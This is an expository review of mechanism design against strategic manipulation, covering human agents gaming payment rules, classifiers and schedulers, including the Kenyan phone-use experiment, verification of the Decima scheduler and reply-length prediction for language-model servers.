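*Surrogate Optimal Control for Strategic Multi-Agent Systems* (Hespanhol and Aswani, 2019) designs a payment scheme for a building manager who controls the heating and cooling of several apartments. Heat leaks between apartments, so one occupant's choice affects the others. The manager knows how heat moves through the building, but not which temperatures the occupants want or how they weigh comfort against energy use.

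Describing a preference in full would take an endless list of values. Each occupant instead sends the manager a limited set of numbers:

- weights for temperature and energy use at each step
- the temperatures that the occupant expects in the apartment
- a "sensitivity", the cost to the occupant of a small change in the heat reaching the apartment
- upper and lower limits on temperature and energy use

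The manager puts the weights into the same simple cost formula for every occupant and calculates the best plan for the whole building. It also tells each occupant how much heat to expect from the neighbours.

One part of the fee charges an occupant for the effect on the neighbours, based on the sensitivities those neighbours reported. If a tenth of each extra degree reaches the apartment next door, and the neighbour there reported a sensitivity of 2 per degree, an occupant who keeps a room 3 degrees above the manager's reference temperature pays 0.1 × 2 × 3, or 0.6 per step. The rest penalises occupants whose expected temperatures or sensitivities differ from those in the manager's plan, which discourages a neighbour from overstating the harm.

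An occupant can dictate the temperature of a room by setting the upper and lower limits to the same value, provided the manager can still find a workable plan. The fee makes this unattractive. In the equilibrium that Hespanhol and Aswani describe, occupants set no limits, report weights that match their true costs, and get the plan that a fully informed manager would choose.

This is again a Nash equilibrium, so honesty is the best choice only if the others are honest. Occupants would also have to know the best plan to find the right reports, so they would need to learn by trial and error. Hespanhol and Aswani simulated this with four rooms and a changing outdoor temperature. Within a few steps, the total cost fell to the level that a fully informed manager would achieve. A manager who aimed for the average of the desired temperatures did much worse.

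In the simulation, however, every occupant updated the weights with a formula based on true preferences, so it tested whether honest occupants and the manager could find a good plan, not whether a dishonest occupant could profit. The mechanism also assumes that the current room temperatures are reported correctly. An occupant with a false thermometer could still get a warmer room without paying for it, so a real building would need sensor checks in addition to the fees.

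### A model learned from the agents' own reports

These methods all assume that the operator knows how the system behaves. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) uses dynamic watermarking to match each car in view to its network address, but it still introduces the method with known values of a and b. If the operator has to estimate these values from reports, an agent can mislead the operator before the tests begin.

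Suppose the occupant with the false thermometer was already subtracting 2 degrees while the operator collected data for its model. Each false report is then 0.2 degrees lower than the equation predicts with the true values of a and b. If the operator includes a constant in its model, it will mistake this difference for a steady heat loss of 0.2 degrees per step, and the controller will heat the room to make up for it. The room will then be 2 degrees too warm instead of 1.8. Both watermarking tests will give the results expected of an honest sensor, because the reports respond correctly to the secret signal and the model's constant already accounts for the error.

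Watermarking would still catch an agent that changed its lie later. If the occupant had doubled every reading while the operator fitted the model and then reported honestly, the room would seem to respond only half as strongly to the secret signal as the model predicts. The tests check whether a sensor still behaves as it did when the operator fitted the model, so the operator needs an independent source of data for that period. It could install its own thermometer for a few weeks, or use one to check a random sample of the occupant's reports, much like the audited payments for AI agents discussed later.

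In the layered scheme, an agent can also lie about its preferences. In Ma and Kumar's four-agent example, the first agent earns 0.629 by reporting honestly when the operator knows everyone's costs. When the agents report their own costs at the start, the first agent earns 0.631 by overstating its cost of deviations by 30% and then reporting every shock as zero. The gain is only 0.3%, but it breaks the guarantee. Ma and Kumar also suggest that the operator could use experience to choose the constant that prevents a subsidy, but warn that agents may learn to influence it over time.

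They propose taking the cost and system parameters from reports in the day-ahead market, where agents commit to buying or selling electricity one day in advance. If the operator settles the whole plan in that market at once, VCG payments make honest reporting the best strategy. But the proof covers only day-ahead earnings. An agent that expects the operator to reuse its report the next day will also consider what a false report could earn it then.

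## A field experiment in Kenya on models trained to expect manipulation

Watermarks and pivot charges are ways to keep reports honest. An operator can instead accept that agents will change their inputs and choose a decision rule that still works when they do. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tried this on phone users in Kenya. They believe it was the first field experiment of its kind.

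### A threshold that allows for gaming

In strategic classification, the game that Hardt and colleagues describe, the operator first publishes a rule. An agent whose true input is x then reports the value x′ that maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the value of the resulting decision to the agent, and c is the cost of changing the input. The agent therefore changes the input only if the gain exceeds c, and the operator chooses its rule to account for this.

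Suppose a lender wants to approve people who normally make at least 20 calls a week. Approval is worth 100 shillings to an applicant, and each extra call costs 12. An applicant will make up to 8 extra calls, which cost 96 shillings, but not 9, which cost 108. With a threshold of 20 calls, everyone who normally makes 12 or more gets approved. If the lender raises the threshold to 28, only people who normally make 20 or more will reach it, so the lender approves the right people again. But an applicant who normally makes 20 calls now has to spend 96 shillings on calls they don't otherwise need.

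This works only because extra calls cost everyone the same. If one person pays 6 shillings a call and another pays 24, no single threshold sorts both correctly. The first will make up to 16 extra calls and can reach 28 from a normal level of 12, while the second will make at most 4 and can reach 28 only from a normal level of at least 24.

### Why easily changed inputs lose weight

Björkegren and colleagues studied a rule that pays each person α + βx instead of accepting or rejecting them. They assume that costs rise with the square of the change, as Hennessy and Goodhart do, so a typical person shifts the input by β/c. They then multiply this by a factor γ for each person's skill at gaming. Their manipulation-aware rule uses the α and β that minimise the average of

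(y − α − β(x + γβ/c))²

where y is the payment a fully informed operator would make. Ordinary regression leaves out γβ/c.

For example, suppose the right payment equals x, which has a variance of 1. Half the people cannot manipulate x, and the others raise it by 2 for every unit of weight the operator puts on it. The operator can lower α to cancel the average inflation, but then it overpays those who manipulate and underpays the rest.

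| Weight on x | Squared error from underrating real differences | Squared error from uneven manipulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

A lower weight reduces the damage because people inflate x by less and each unit of inflation changes the payment by less. But it also introduces the error shown in the second column, which remains even if nobody manipulates.

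An easily changed input does not always get less weight. If everyone manipulates equally well, changing α is enough to correct for it, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's simple case. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, an earlier version of the study (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), adds that the weight may even rise if the people the operator wants to reach are also better at manipulating, because their manipulation then helps identify them.

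Björkegren and colleagues also simulated a deliberately severe case, in which the most informative of three inputs was the easiest to change. The ordinary rule had a squared error of 0.25 on honest data and 4,198 once people responded to it. Retraining the rule made it alternate between two poor versions, and it had not settled after 1,000 rounds. The manipulation-aware rule had a squared error of 6.9 when people responded to it and 7.3 on honest data, far worse than the ordinary rule's 0.25.

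### Measuring what it costs to game a phone

Some Kenyan lenders decide on small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones. At the time of the experiment, 27% of Kenyan adults owed money on such a loan. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day.

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people for appearing to have a certain characteristic. With the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, they recruited 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. Their app recorded more than 1,000 indicators of phone use and gave each participant a new task every week:

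- In control weeks, participants earned the same whatever they did, which revealed their normal behaviour.
- In simple challenges, the app paid for a single behaviour at a randomly chosen rate, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Some rates were negative.
- In complex challenges, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, for instance, high earners.

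Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) also set a minimum payment of 50 shillings, so nobody lost money by taking part (*Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, online appendix).

The simple challenges provided the estimates of c. If a small reward produces many extra texts, texts must be cheap to manipulate.

| Behaviour | Estimated c | Increase the model expects for a reward of 1 shilling each |
|---|---|---|
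| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people not in the contact list | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Average call length, in seconds | 3.1 million | Almost none |

The individual estimates are rough. In a direct comparison, each extra shilling of reward raised the number of texts sent by 24.5, with a standard error of 16. The evidence that people responded to the rewards at all is much stronger. Participants at the 90th percentile of skill found manipulation twice as easy as those at the 10th.

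The researchers then fitted an ordinary rule and a manipulation-aware rule for each characteristic. They allowed each rule at most three inputs, so that participants could read it on a small screen. These are the weights for income, in shillings per call or text:

| Input | Ordinary rule | Manipulation-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | Not used |
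| Texts sent or received in the evening | Not used | −0.121 |

The weight falls by 13% on calls and by 73% on texts, which are much cheaper. An operator could instead remove a suspect input, as the United States did with intensive-care status in liver allocation. In simulations with the phone data, Björkegren and colleagues found that removing the most easily changed inputs discarded useful information, and that their method performed better.

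### Secret and disclosed rules

In the complex challenges, the researchers randomly assigned participants to an ordinary or a manipulation-aware rule and either kept the rule secret or disclosed it. Participants always knew the characteristic and the possible reward. If the researchers disclosed the rule, participants also saw the formula in plain words and a calculator with sliders that showed what different behaviour would earn. Once participants had seen the formula for a characteristic, they never received a secret challenge for it.

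The table gives the root mean square difference between what the rule paid and what it should have paid, averaged over all the characteristics.

| Error in dollars | Ordinary rule | Manipulation-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, with no reason to manipulate | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Secret rule in use | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Disclosed rule in use | 4.64 | 4.13 |

The manipulation-aware rule was 2% less accurate than the ordinary rule on the control data, but its error was 11% smaller when participants knew the formula. Disclosing the formula raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. Replacing a secret ordinary rule with a disclosed manipulation-aware one would raise an operator's error by 9%.

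These averages are based on more than 1,200 weekly results for each combination of rule and disclosure. The income challenge alone had at most 90 results per combination. The disclosed manipulation-aware rule also did better in that challenge, by $0.19, but the difference could easily be chance, since the standard errors for the two rules were about $0.18 and $0.20.

Secrecy protected the ordinary rule partly because participants guessed badly about what it rewarded. When the income rule was secret, they made slightly fewer calls and sent more texts on average, which would have lowered their pay, though these changes could have been due to chance. Across all the challenges, 38% of the measured changes were in the rewarded direction when the rule was secret, compared with 75% when it was disclosed.

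That protection ends once someone works out the formula or leaks it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an even earlier version of the study, cites a Colombian welfare programme whose eligibility formula became known to local officials. The manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget. An operator that intends to keep its rule secret could therefore use a manipulation-aware rule in case it becomes known, since this approach lost little accuracy in Kenya.

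The experiment also showed that people gamed the ordinary rule much less effectively than the model of behaviour predicted. The model predicted that disclosure would raise the rule's error to $7.78, but the measured error was $4.64. Participants had only a week to respond to each challenge, and borrowers with months to practise and share tactics might game a rule more effectively.

Phone use also predicted the characteristics poorly, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence. If it explained the other characteristics equally badly, paying everyone the same amount would have produced an error of about $3.72, lower than that of either disclosed rule. The results are good evidence that anticipating manipulation limits the damage, but much weaker evidence that an operator should base payments on phone data.

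### Agents who withhold data

Some agents cannot falsify an input but can leave it out. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of American college applicants, who can take the SAT, the ACT or both. A college cannot tell an applicant who took only the ACT from one who took both and is hiding a bad SAT score. If every honest applicant had both scores, the college could reject anyone who submitted only one.

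In the example, each score is high or low, and the eight possible combinations are equally common. Among applicants with a high ACT score and no SAT score, 60% deserve a place, so the college wants to accept them. Among those with a high ACT score and a low SAT score, only 30% do, but they can hide the SAT score and look like the first group.

| Policy | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Accept applicants with only a high ACT score, and nobody hides a score | 25% |
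| Same policy, but applicants hide bad scores | 30% |
| Reject applicants with only a high ACT score | 27.5% |

Rejecting them is the best the college can do if applicants hide scores, because nobody then gains by hiding one.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues developed three ways to remove this gain from a trained model. One calculates the best rule when the operator knows how common every combination of inputs is. Another trains several models on different sets of inputs and accepts an applicant if any model does, so submitting more data cannot hurt an applicant's chances.

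The simplest is a restricted form of logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted inputs and accepts totals above a cutoff. The operator codes every input as zero or more, counts missing inputs as zero and allows no negative weights, so leaving something out can never raise the total. If an input counts against the applicant, such as the number of missed payments, the operator can subtract it from a fixed maximum so that fewer missed payments earn more points.

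The researchers tested the methods on credit data from four countries, after deleting 20% of the values at random to represent information missing for honest reasons. They compared the methods against ordinary logistic regression, filling each gap with the average or most common value. Under that approach, applicants gained by hiding a value that was worse than its replacement.

| Data | Ordinary model, nothing hidden | Ordinary model, data hidden | Restricted model |
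|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% correct | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

Guessing would be right half the time in these balanced data sets, so hidden data made the ordinary model almost useless in two of the four. When nobody hid anything, the restricted model was 0.4 to 3 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one. The simulation assumed that every applicant withheld whatever was most profitable to omit, and real applicants would probably reduce accuracy less.

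### Wrong costs and honest losers

Agents can withhold data at no cost, so these methods need no estimate of c. The Kenyan method needs one, and running an experiment to obtain it is expensive. Björkegren and colleagues therefore also asked 171 people, including academics, research assistants and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. These predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the costs measured in the experiment. In the researchers' simulations, a disclosed income rule based on the predictions had an error of $3.64, compared with $3.59 using the measured costs and $3.88 for the ordinary rule. For intelligence, using the predictions brought no improvement.

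The costs of manipulating behaviour also change. If calls became cheaper or a service began sending automatic texts, the operator would have to estimate those costs again. But a manipulation-aware rule can still outperform an ordinary one when the estimates are wrong. In a version of the severe simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, the manipulation-aware rule had a squared error of 1.9 with the right costs. The error rose to 10.8 when they doubled the costs and ignored links between behaviours, compared with 3,961 for the ordinary rule.

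Even with perfect estimates, some honest people are worse off. In the earlier example with a weight of 0.6, the operator deducts 0.36 from everyone, including people who inflated nothing, to offset the average inflation. This hurts people who lack the means to manipulate or do not know how the most. In the admissions example, the college rejects applicants who took only the ACT and did well, although most of them deserve a place. Krishnaswamy and colleagues warn that this could be unfair to groups whose data are more often incomplete, much as immigrants without a credit history may be unable to get a credit card.

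Manipulation also wastes the agents' effort. Björkegren and colleagues show that an operator can include this effort in its own loss when it fits the rule. The rule then usually shifts further towards inputs that are hard to change.

### From payments to queues and controllers

In the Kenya experiment, each participant's payment depended only on their own phone use and rose steadily with each rewarded action. In a queue, the gain from a false report depends on everyone else's reports, since the same small change might move a job ahead of ten others or none. An operator would have to replace the simple formula β/c with a model of how agents compete for places.

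The method of measuring how hard it is to manipulate an input is easier to apply in other settings. A supercomputer operator could randomly vary how much a user's recent run times count towards a job's place in the queue, then see whether users submit trivial jobs more often when run times count for more. An organ exchange could hardly experiment with patients' priority like this.

Lowering an input's weight also works only if changing the input takes effort or money. A user who declares 1 minute instead of 10 only types a different number, so c is close to zero and the manipulation-aware rule would give the declaration almost no weight. An operator needs audits, penalties or payments to get useful information from such a declaration.

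Feedback control is harder to model because a false report can change the true value being reported. In the experiment, a participant who sent fewer texts to look rich did not become richer. In a heated room, however, a false reading changes the heating and therefore the next true temperature. The operator would have to predict how the agent's reports and the room's temperature affect each other over many steps, and the Kenyan experiment did not test a model that does this.

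## A neural cluster scheduler tested for strategy-proofness

Björkegren and colleagues accounted for manipulation when they fitted their payment rule. Developers of learned schedulers usually aim only for speed, so an operator has to check afterwards whether users could gain by lying. In *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022) ran this check on Decima, a neural scheduler for computing clusters that Mao and colleagues introduced in 2019.

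### How Decima picks the next stage

Decima schedules jobs that consist of several stages. A job might read two files in separate stages and combine them in another, which cannot start until both files are ready. Each stage contains one or more tasks that can run at the same time on different executors, the cluster's worker processes. Decima treats a job as a graph, with an arrow from each stage to any stage that needs its output. It then chooses what to run next:

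1. It describes each stage by five numbers. Three of them concern executors, such as how many the job already has. The other two are the number of tasks in the stage and their total duration.
2. A graph neural network combines each stage's numbers with those of connected stages, so the result also reflects the rest of the job.
3. Another network turns this result, together with a summary of all the waiting jobs, into a score for every stage that is ready to run.
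4. Decima runs the stage with the highest score, updates the graph and starts again.

The network learns by trial and error in a simulated cluster. Wu and colleagues used the published code to train their own copy on standard database queries and a workload record from the Chinese company Alibaba. They stopped after 10,000 simulated runs, when the average time to complete a job had leveled off.

The simulator supplies accurate features for each job, and training rewards the network for finishing jobs sooner. Training never compares an accurately reported job with an inflated copy, and it doesn't penalize the network for scoring the inflated copy higher. Giving higher scores for more work could even help on accurate data, for instance if a stage with many tasks fills executors that would otherwise stand idle.

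### The property in words

In Wu and colleagues' test, Decima first receives honest reports and chooses a stage of one job to run. The owner of another job that is waiting may then overstate the task count and total duration of any of its stages that are ready to run, up to a fixed multiple. Decima passes if no such overstatement would make it choose one of those stages instead.

For example, suppose a stage has 10 tasks that take 100 seconds in total, and the limit is 20 times the true values. Its owner may claim 50 tasks and 1,000 seconds, or 200 tasks and 2,000 seconds. The owner may not claim 200 tasks and 500 seconds, because the average task would then look shorter than it is.

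This is much narrower than strategy-proofness as defined earlier, because it covers only overstatement. In the three-job queue, the owner of the 10-minute job gained by declaring too little. Decima could pass all of these tests and still let a user gain by understatement.

### Proving that no lie works

Wu and colleagues built a tool, vegas, that tests the property for every claim within the limits at once. Trying a few thousand inflated claims individually could miss a profitable one. The tool passes the whole range of possible inputs through the network and calculates a range for each score. If the inflated stage's highest possible score is below a rival's lowest, no claim in the range can win.

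The calculated ranges widen at every layer, and Decima's network has 140 layers once the tool has written out all its steps. The ranges of two stages' scores therefore usually overlap, even when the inflated stage could never win. To narrow them, vegas also works backwards from the outcome that would violate the property. In a small example by Wu and colleagues, one value inside the network would have to be −1.5 or lower for the property to fail, but the permitted inputs can only produce values between −0.1 and 1, so the property holds. If working in both directions doesn't settle the question, an exact solver searches for a counterexample, meaning a specific false claim that succeeds.

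Wu and colleagues also checked sequences of five decisions, because a false claim can change which stages run later. They took a job that Decima would not schedule in the next five decisions if the job's owner were honest. The property fails if an inflated claim could get one of the job's ready stages chosen within those five decisions.

| | One decision | Five decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Largest permitted inflation | 20 times | 10 times |
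| Properties checked | 298 | 30 |
| Proved | 257 | 22 |
| Disproved by a counterexample | 20 | 8 |
| Undecided | 28 | 0 |

The printed totals for single decisions add up to 305 instead of 298, and a separate table by Wu and colleagues lists 275 queries as solved, although the proved and disproved queries add up to 277. These discrepancies do not affect the main finding, since one valid counterexample is enough to show that Decima is not strategy-proof.

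The counts also do not give a failure rate, because Wu and colleagues chose hard cases for their tool. They picked moments when the two leading jobs had scores so similar that a small change could reverse their order, and let the owner of the runner-up lie. For five decisions, they reported only on situations in which an approximate version of the tool, which needs less computation, had considered sequences that could not happen. Decima would probably fail less often in situations chosen at random, but the study did not measure this.

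A counterexample shows that a job can jump ahead, but not how much sooner it finishes or how long the others wait. Each proof applies only to one set of jobs at one moment. Solved queries with ten jobs took more than five minutes on average on 32 processor threads, so an operator could not run the check before every decision. Wu and colleagues suggest changing the training, perhaps by including the verifier in it. Retraining on the counterexamples alone would not rule out others.

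### One slot and three bidders

An operator can avoid this search by designing the allocation rule and the price together so that no user can profit by lying. Suppose Dana, Eli and Finn want the same slot on a machine. The operator gives it to the highest bidder, who pays the lowest bid that would still have won, called the critical payment.

| Bidder | True value | Lowest winning bid | Gain from an honest bid | Gain from bidding enough to win |
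|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Eli | 7 | 10 | 0 | −3 |
| Finn | 4 | 10 | 0 | −6 |

As in the earlier example with two machine owners, the winner's own bid does not set the price, so Dana pays 7 whether she bids 8 or 80.

The method requires a monotone rule, under which a higher bid never turns a winner into a loser. A learned rule may break this condition. Suppose it accepted Dana's bids between 7 and 9 but rejected higher ones because it had seen few of them in training. Dana, whose true value is 10, would then bid 8. Changing the price would not fix this, because Dana would gain by bidding 8 at any price that someone with a true value of 8 would accept.

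Jobs also differ in length. Suppose Dana's job takes two hours, the others' jobs take one hour each, and the operator now ranks jobs by value per hour.

| Bidder | True value | Hours needed | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Eli | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Finn | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Eli wins and pays 5, the lowest bid that would have matched Dana's value per hour. If Dana claims to need only one hour, she wins and pays 7, but the machine stops her job halfway and she gets nothing. If Eli claims to need two hours, his lowest winning bid rises to 10. Lying about length doesn't help either, provided that declaring a longer job never improves the chance of winning. The test of Decima checked much the same condition, but only after training.

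### A learned allocator that cannot reward overstatement

In *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026) build these conditions into a neural network. Tasks arrive one at a time, and each task's owner reports its value, its duration and the amount of each resource it needs. The operator must accept or reject the task immediately, without knowing what will arrive next.

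The network estimates how much more total value the operator can expect from accepting the task than from rejecting it, and the operator accepts if the difference is zero or more. The reported value enters the network only through positive weights. Duration and resource needs enter reversed, so that larger claims lower the estimate. The later layers combine these inputs using smoothed maximum and minimum functions, which preserve the direction of each input's effect. Training can therefore change how strongly each claim counts, but reporting a higher value can never lower the estimate, and reporting a longer duration can never raise it. The current time and the occupancy of the machines can influence the decision in any direction, because the task's owner does not report them.

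To set the price, the operator holds the other inputs fixed and searches for the lowest value the network would accept. It tries the middle of the possible range, keeps the half that contains the threshold and repeats until the remaining range is at most a millionth wide.

Even a small error in this search could break the guarantee. Dehghan and colleagues give an example with an exaggerated search tolerance of 0.01. The exact thresholds are 5.000 for a short task and 5.004 for a longer one, but the search returns 5.010 and 5.004, which would make the longer task cheaper. Their method corrects this by adding the tolerance to the price once for each unit of resources requested and once for each unit of duration beyond the first. The prices become 5.030 and 5.034, so the longer task has the higher price.

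With this correction, Dehghan and colleagues prove that the mechanism is strategy-proof and that no honest owner loses by taking part. The proof holds for any network weights. A network trained on unrepresentative tasks may make poor decisions, but owners still gain nothing by lying.

### What the guarantee costs

The main test involved four resources and two pairs of task types. In each pair, a valuable task needs two resources together, while a less valuable one needs only one of them but for twice as long. The operator should accept the less valuable task if the other resource is busy, because the valuable task cannot run then. If that resource is free, the operator should often wait for the valuable task. An earlier strategy-proof method used a linear rule with the same occupancy weights for every task, and such a rule cannot make the right choices for both pairs.

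Dehghan and colleagues compared the methods on this and four other simulated workloads. The table shows the value each method achieved as a share of the best value possible with hindsight, or of an upper limit on that value.

| Workload | Neural network | Linear rule | First come, first served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four resources, two pairs of task types | 97.8% | 93.8% | 89.0% |
| One resource, 20 tasks | 94.2% | 99.2% | 41.7% |
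| One resource, 100 tasks | 91.2% | 88.8% | 55.9% |
| Two resources, widely varying tasks | 81.2% | 79.2% | 77.0% |
| Two resources, some tasks needing both | 95.3% | 95.9% | 74.1% |

The network has a clear advantage on the workload designed to defeat a linear rule. Results on the other workloads are mixed, and its small lead with 100 tasks could be due to chance. A handwritten rule, tuned on the same simulated runs used to score it, also reached 97.3% on the first workload. When trained to imitate a rule of this kind, the network reached 97.5% after 261 seconds, while training by trial and error took about six and a half hours to reach 97.8%. The copied rule doesn't have to be strategy-proof, because the guarantee comes from the network's structure and the price.

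The researchers also searched for profitable lies in two networks without the full set of constraints. At the worst point in training on the first workload, the search found one in 43% of the situations examined for a network with no constraints and 29% for a network constrained only on reported value, so controlling the direction of the bid alone is not enough. By the end of training, the search found none in either network, but the unconstrained one had started accepting every task that fitted and charging nothing. The search covered only a grid of false reports, so it could have missed others. The fully constrained network needs no such search except to check the software, because the proof already rules out profitable lies.

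On the first workload, the operator collected more than 94% of the value of the completed tasks in payments meant to keep task owners honest. The operator of a shared research cluster would have to charge in something users care about, such as computing credits.

The guarantee also assumes that each owner has one task and that the operator sees when it arrives. Suppose the operator can't see arrivals, and the price is 8 now because the machine is nearly full but will be zero in the next slot. An owner who can wait saves 8 by pretending that the task arrived later. Dehghan and colleagues leave delayed arrivals and repeated dealings for future work. Their mechanism couldn't simply replace Decima, which queues jobs and schedules them stage by stage.

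### Using predictions without trusting them

Another approach is to withhold the agents' reports from the learned model. Research on this approach covers a different scheduling problem, in which the agents own the machines and report how long each job would take on them. The operator wants the last job to finish as early as possible.

The rule from the two-machine example, in which the lowest reported time wins, is still strategy-proof if the operator applies it to each job separately, but it can produce a slow schedule. With ten jobs and ten machines, if one machine needs 0.99 hours per job and the others need 1 hour, the faster machine gets every job and finishes after 9.9 hours, although giving each machine one job would take only 1 hour. Chan, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Consistency–Robustness Tradeoffs for Strategyproof Scheduling with Predictions*, cite a recent proof that, with *n* machines,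 no deterministic strategy-proof method can guarantee better than *n* times the best possible finishing time.

That limit assumes that the operator knows nothing about the machines beforehand. When a learned model predicts all the processing times, researchers judge a method by its finishing time as a multiple of the best possible one. *Consistency* is the highest multiple when the predictions are exactly right, and *robustness* is the highest multiple however wrong they are. An operator that ignores the reports and follows the best plan for the predicted times has perfect consistency. But it has no robustness guarantee, because a single wrong prediction could send a job to a machine that takes a thousand times longer than expected.

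*Strategyproof Scheduling with Predictions* (Balkanski, Gkatzelis and Tan, 2022) uses weights to combine predictions with the machines' reported times. Before any machine reports, the operator makes a plan from the predictions and calculates a weight for each machine on each job. Each job then goes to the machine with the lowest product of reported time and weight.

Suppose machine A needs 9 hours for either of two jobs and machine B needs 10. The best plan gives job 1 to A and job 2 to B, which finishes both in 10 hours. To get this plan, the operator puts a weight of 1.25 on A for job 2 and a weight of 1 on everything else. A's 9 hours for job 2 then count as 11.25, so B gets the job. To win it, A would have to report less than 8 hours, and it would be paid for 8 hours while working 9. If the prediction was wrong and B needs 50 hours for job 2, the job goes to A when B reports honestly.

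Chan and colleagues improved how the operator makes the plan. The 2022 method, ScaledGreedy, and the 2026 method, EdgeSkip, both begin with a reasonable schedule for the predicted times and move jobs to machines that should run them faster, taking the largest speed-ups first. ScaledGreedy stops sending jobs to a machine once a move takes it over its limit, while EdgeSkip skips any move that would exceed the limit and goes on to the next. The table gives the guarantees for ten machines, including those of a method by Cole, Gupta and Jangir that needs fewer predictions.

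| Method | Predictions correct | Predictions arbitrarily wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest report wins, no predictions | 10 | 10 |
| Follow the best plan for the predicted times | 1 | No limit |
| ScaledGreedy | 6 | 20 |
| Cole, Gupta and Jangir | 4 | 25 |
| EdgeSkip | 4 | 18 |

With unlimited computing time to find the best starting schedule, EdgeSkip could guarantee a consistency of 4 with a robustness of 12, or a consistency of 2 with a robustness of 18. Chan and colleagues prove that no other method based on such weights can beat this trade-off. They leave open how much a different kind of strategy-proof method could improve on it. At a consistency of 2, for example, they prove only that no strategy-proof method can achieve a robustness below 10.

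These are worst-case limits, and typical results may be much better. Chan and colleagues also tested EdgeSkip on standard scheduling problems with artificially distorted predictions, and it did better than ScaledGreedy in 17 of 21 settings.

### Why a fallback can be gamed

Agents could game a simpler scheme that follows the predictions while they look right and switches to the safe rule when they look wrong, because it would judge the predictions by comparing them with the agents' own reports.

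In the example with machines A and B, the predictions of 9 and 10 hours per job are correct. The operator follows the plan and pays each owner for 10 hours unless a reported time is less than half or more than twice the prediction. If one is, the operator switches to the rule that gives each job to the machine with the lowest reported time and pays its owner for the second-lowest reported time.

| A's report for each job | Rule in use | Jobs for A | A's payment | A's gain | Last job finishes after |
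|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 hours (true) | Plan | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 hours |
| 4 hours (false) | Lowest report wins | 2 | 20 | 2 | 18 hours |

Each rule is strategy-proof by itself. Under the plan, reports change nothing, and under the safe rule, A could do no better than report 9 hours. But A's report also determines which rule applies, and the payments do not account for that. Fining any owner whose report triggers the switch would punish an honest owner whose machine had broken down.

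The weighted methods avoid this because the operator fixes the weights before it sees any report. With the weight of 1.25, A would still win job 2 by falsely reporting 4 hours, but it would be paid 8 hours for 9 hours of work.

A tolerance for wrong predictions must also be built into the weights from the start. Chan and colleagues offer a version of EdgeSkip in which the operator chooses how large an error to allow for. Allowing for predictions wrong by a factor of up to 1.5 sets the planned machine's weight on each job to 1 divided by 1.5², or about 0.44, which makes the plan harder to overturn. With ten machines, the guarantee is then 9 if the largest error is exactly 1.5, and lower for smaller errors. If errors exceed 1.5, the guarantee worsens to about 39, compared with 18 for the ordinary version.

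Chan and colleagues assume that agents have no control over the predictions. That may not hold if the operator trains its model on the machines' past speeds. Suppose A's owner had deliberately run the machine slowly, so that the model predicted 10 hours per job instead of 9. The operator would then have no reason to put extra weight on A for job 2. A could report its true 9 hours, win both jobs and be paid for 10 hours each. The last job would again finish after 18 hours.

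## Requests that look short to a language-model server

Users can mislead Decima by overstating the size of a job. A language-model server can predict the size of a request from its text instead of asking the user. But users write that text, so they still control the input to the prediction.

### Why servers predict the length of a reply

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A 500-token reply therefore occupies the server much longer than a 20-token one, and a reply's length isn't known until the model finishes it. Most servers handle requests in order of arrival, according to *Robust Length Prediction* (2026), so one long reply can hold up many short ones. Shortest-job-first scheduling would reduce the average wait, but it requires a length for each reply before the model starts writing.

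Predictions of reply length are uncertain even if every user is honest, because the model chooses tokens partly at random. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) describes a test in which a model generated 100 replies to each of 1,000 prompts from real chats. For a typical prompt, one reply in ten was more than 4.6 times as long as the median reply to the same prompt.

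Early predictors were separate, smaller language models that read the request. Shahout, Malach and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Stop Me Now*, instead took predictions from the model that writes the reply. Their system, TRAIL, works as follows:

1. As the model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers. TRAIL copies this list from one of the middle layers.
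2. A small neural network turns the list into probabilities for ten ranges of remaining length, between 0 and 512 tokens.
3. TRAIL averages the midpoints of the ranges, weighted by these probabilities. If two ranges centred on 128 and 282 tokens are equally likely, the prediction is 205 tokens.
4. The server works first on the requests with the shortest predicted remainder, and TRAIL updates the prediction after every token.

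A new request can interrupt one that is running. The server must then either store the interrupted request's intermediate results, which take up more memory with every token, or discard them and repeat the work. TRAIL therefore allows interruptions only until a reply reaches a set fraction of the length predicted at the start, 80% by default.

Shahout and colleagues tested TRAIL with Llama 3 8B. On average, requests took 1.66 to 2.01 times as long on a standard server that handled them in order of arrival as they did with TRAIL. The original TRAIL system used a separate model to read each request and make the first prediction of response length. It used Llama's middle layer only to update that prediction later.

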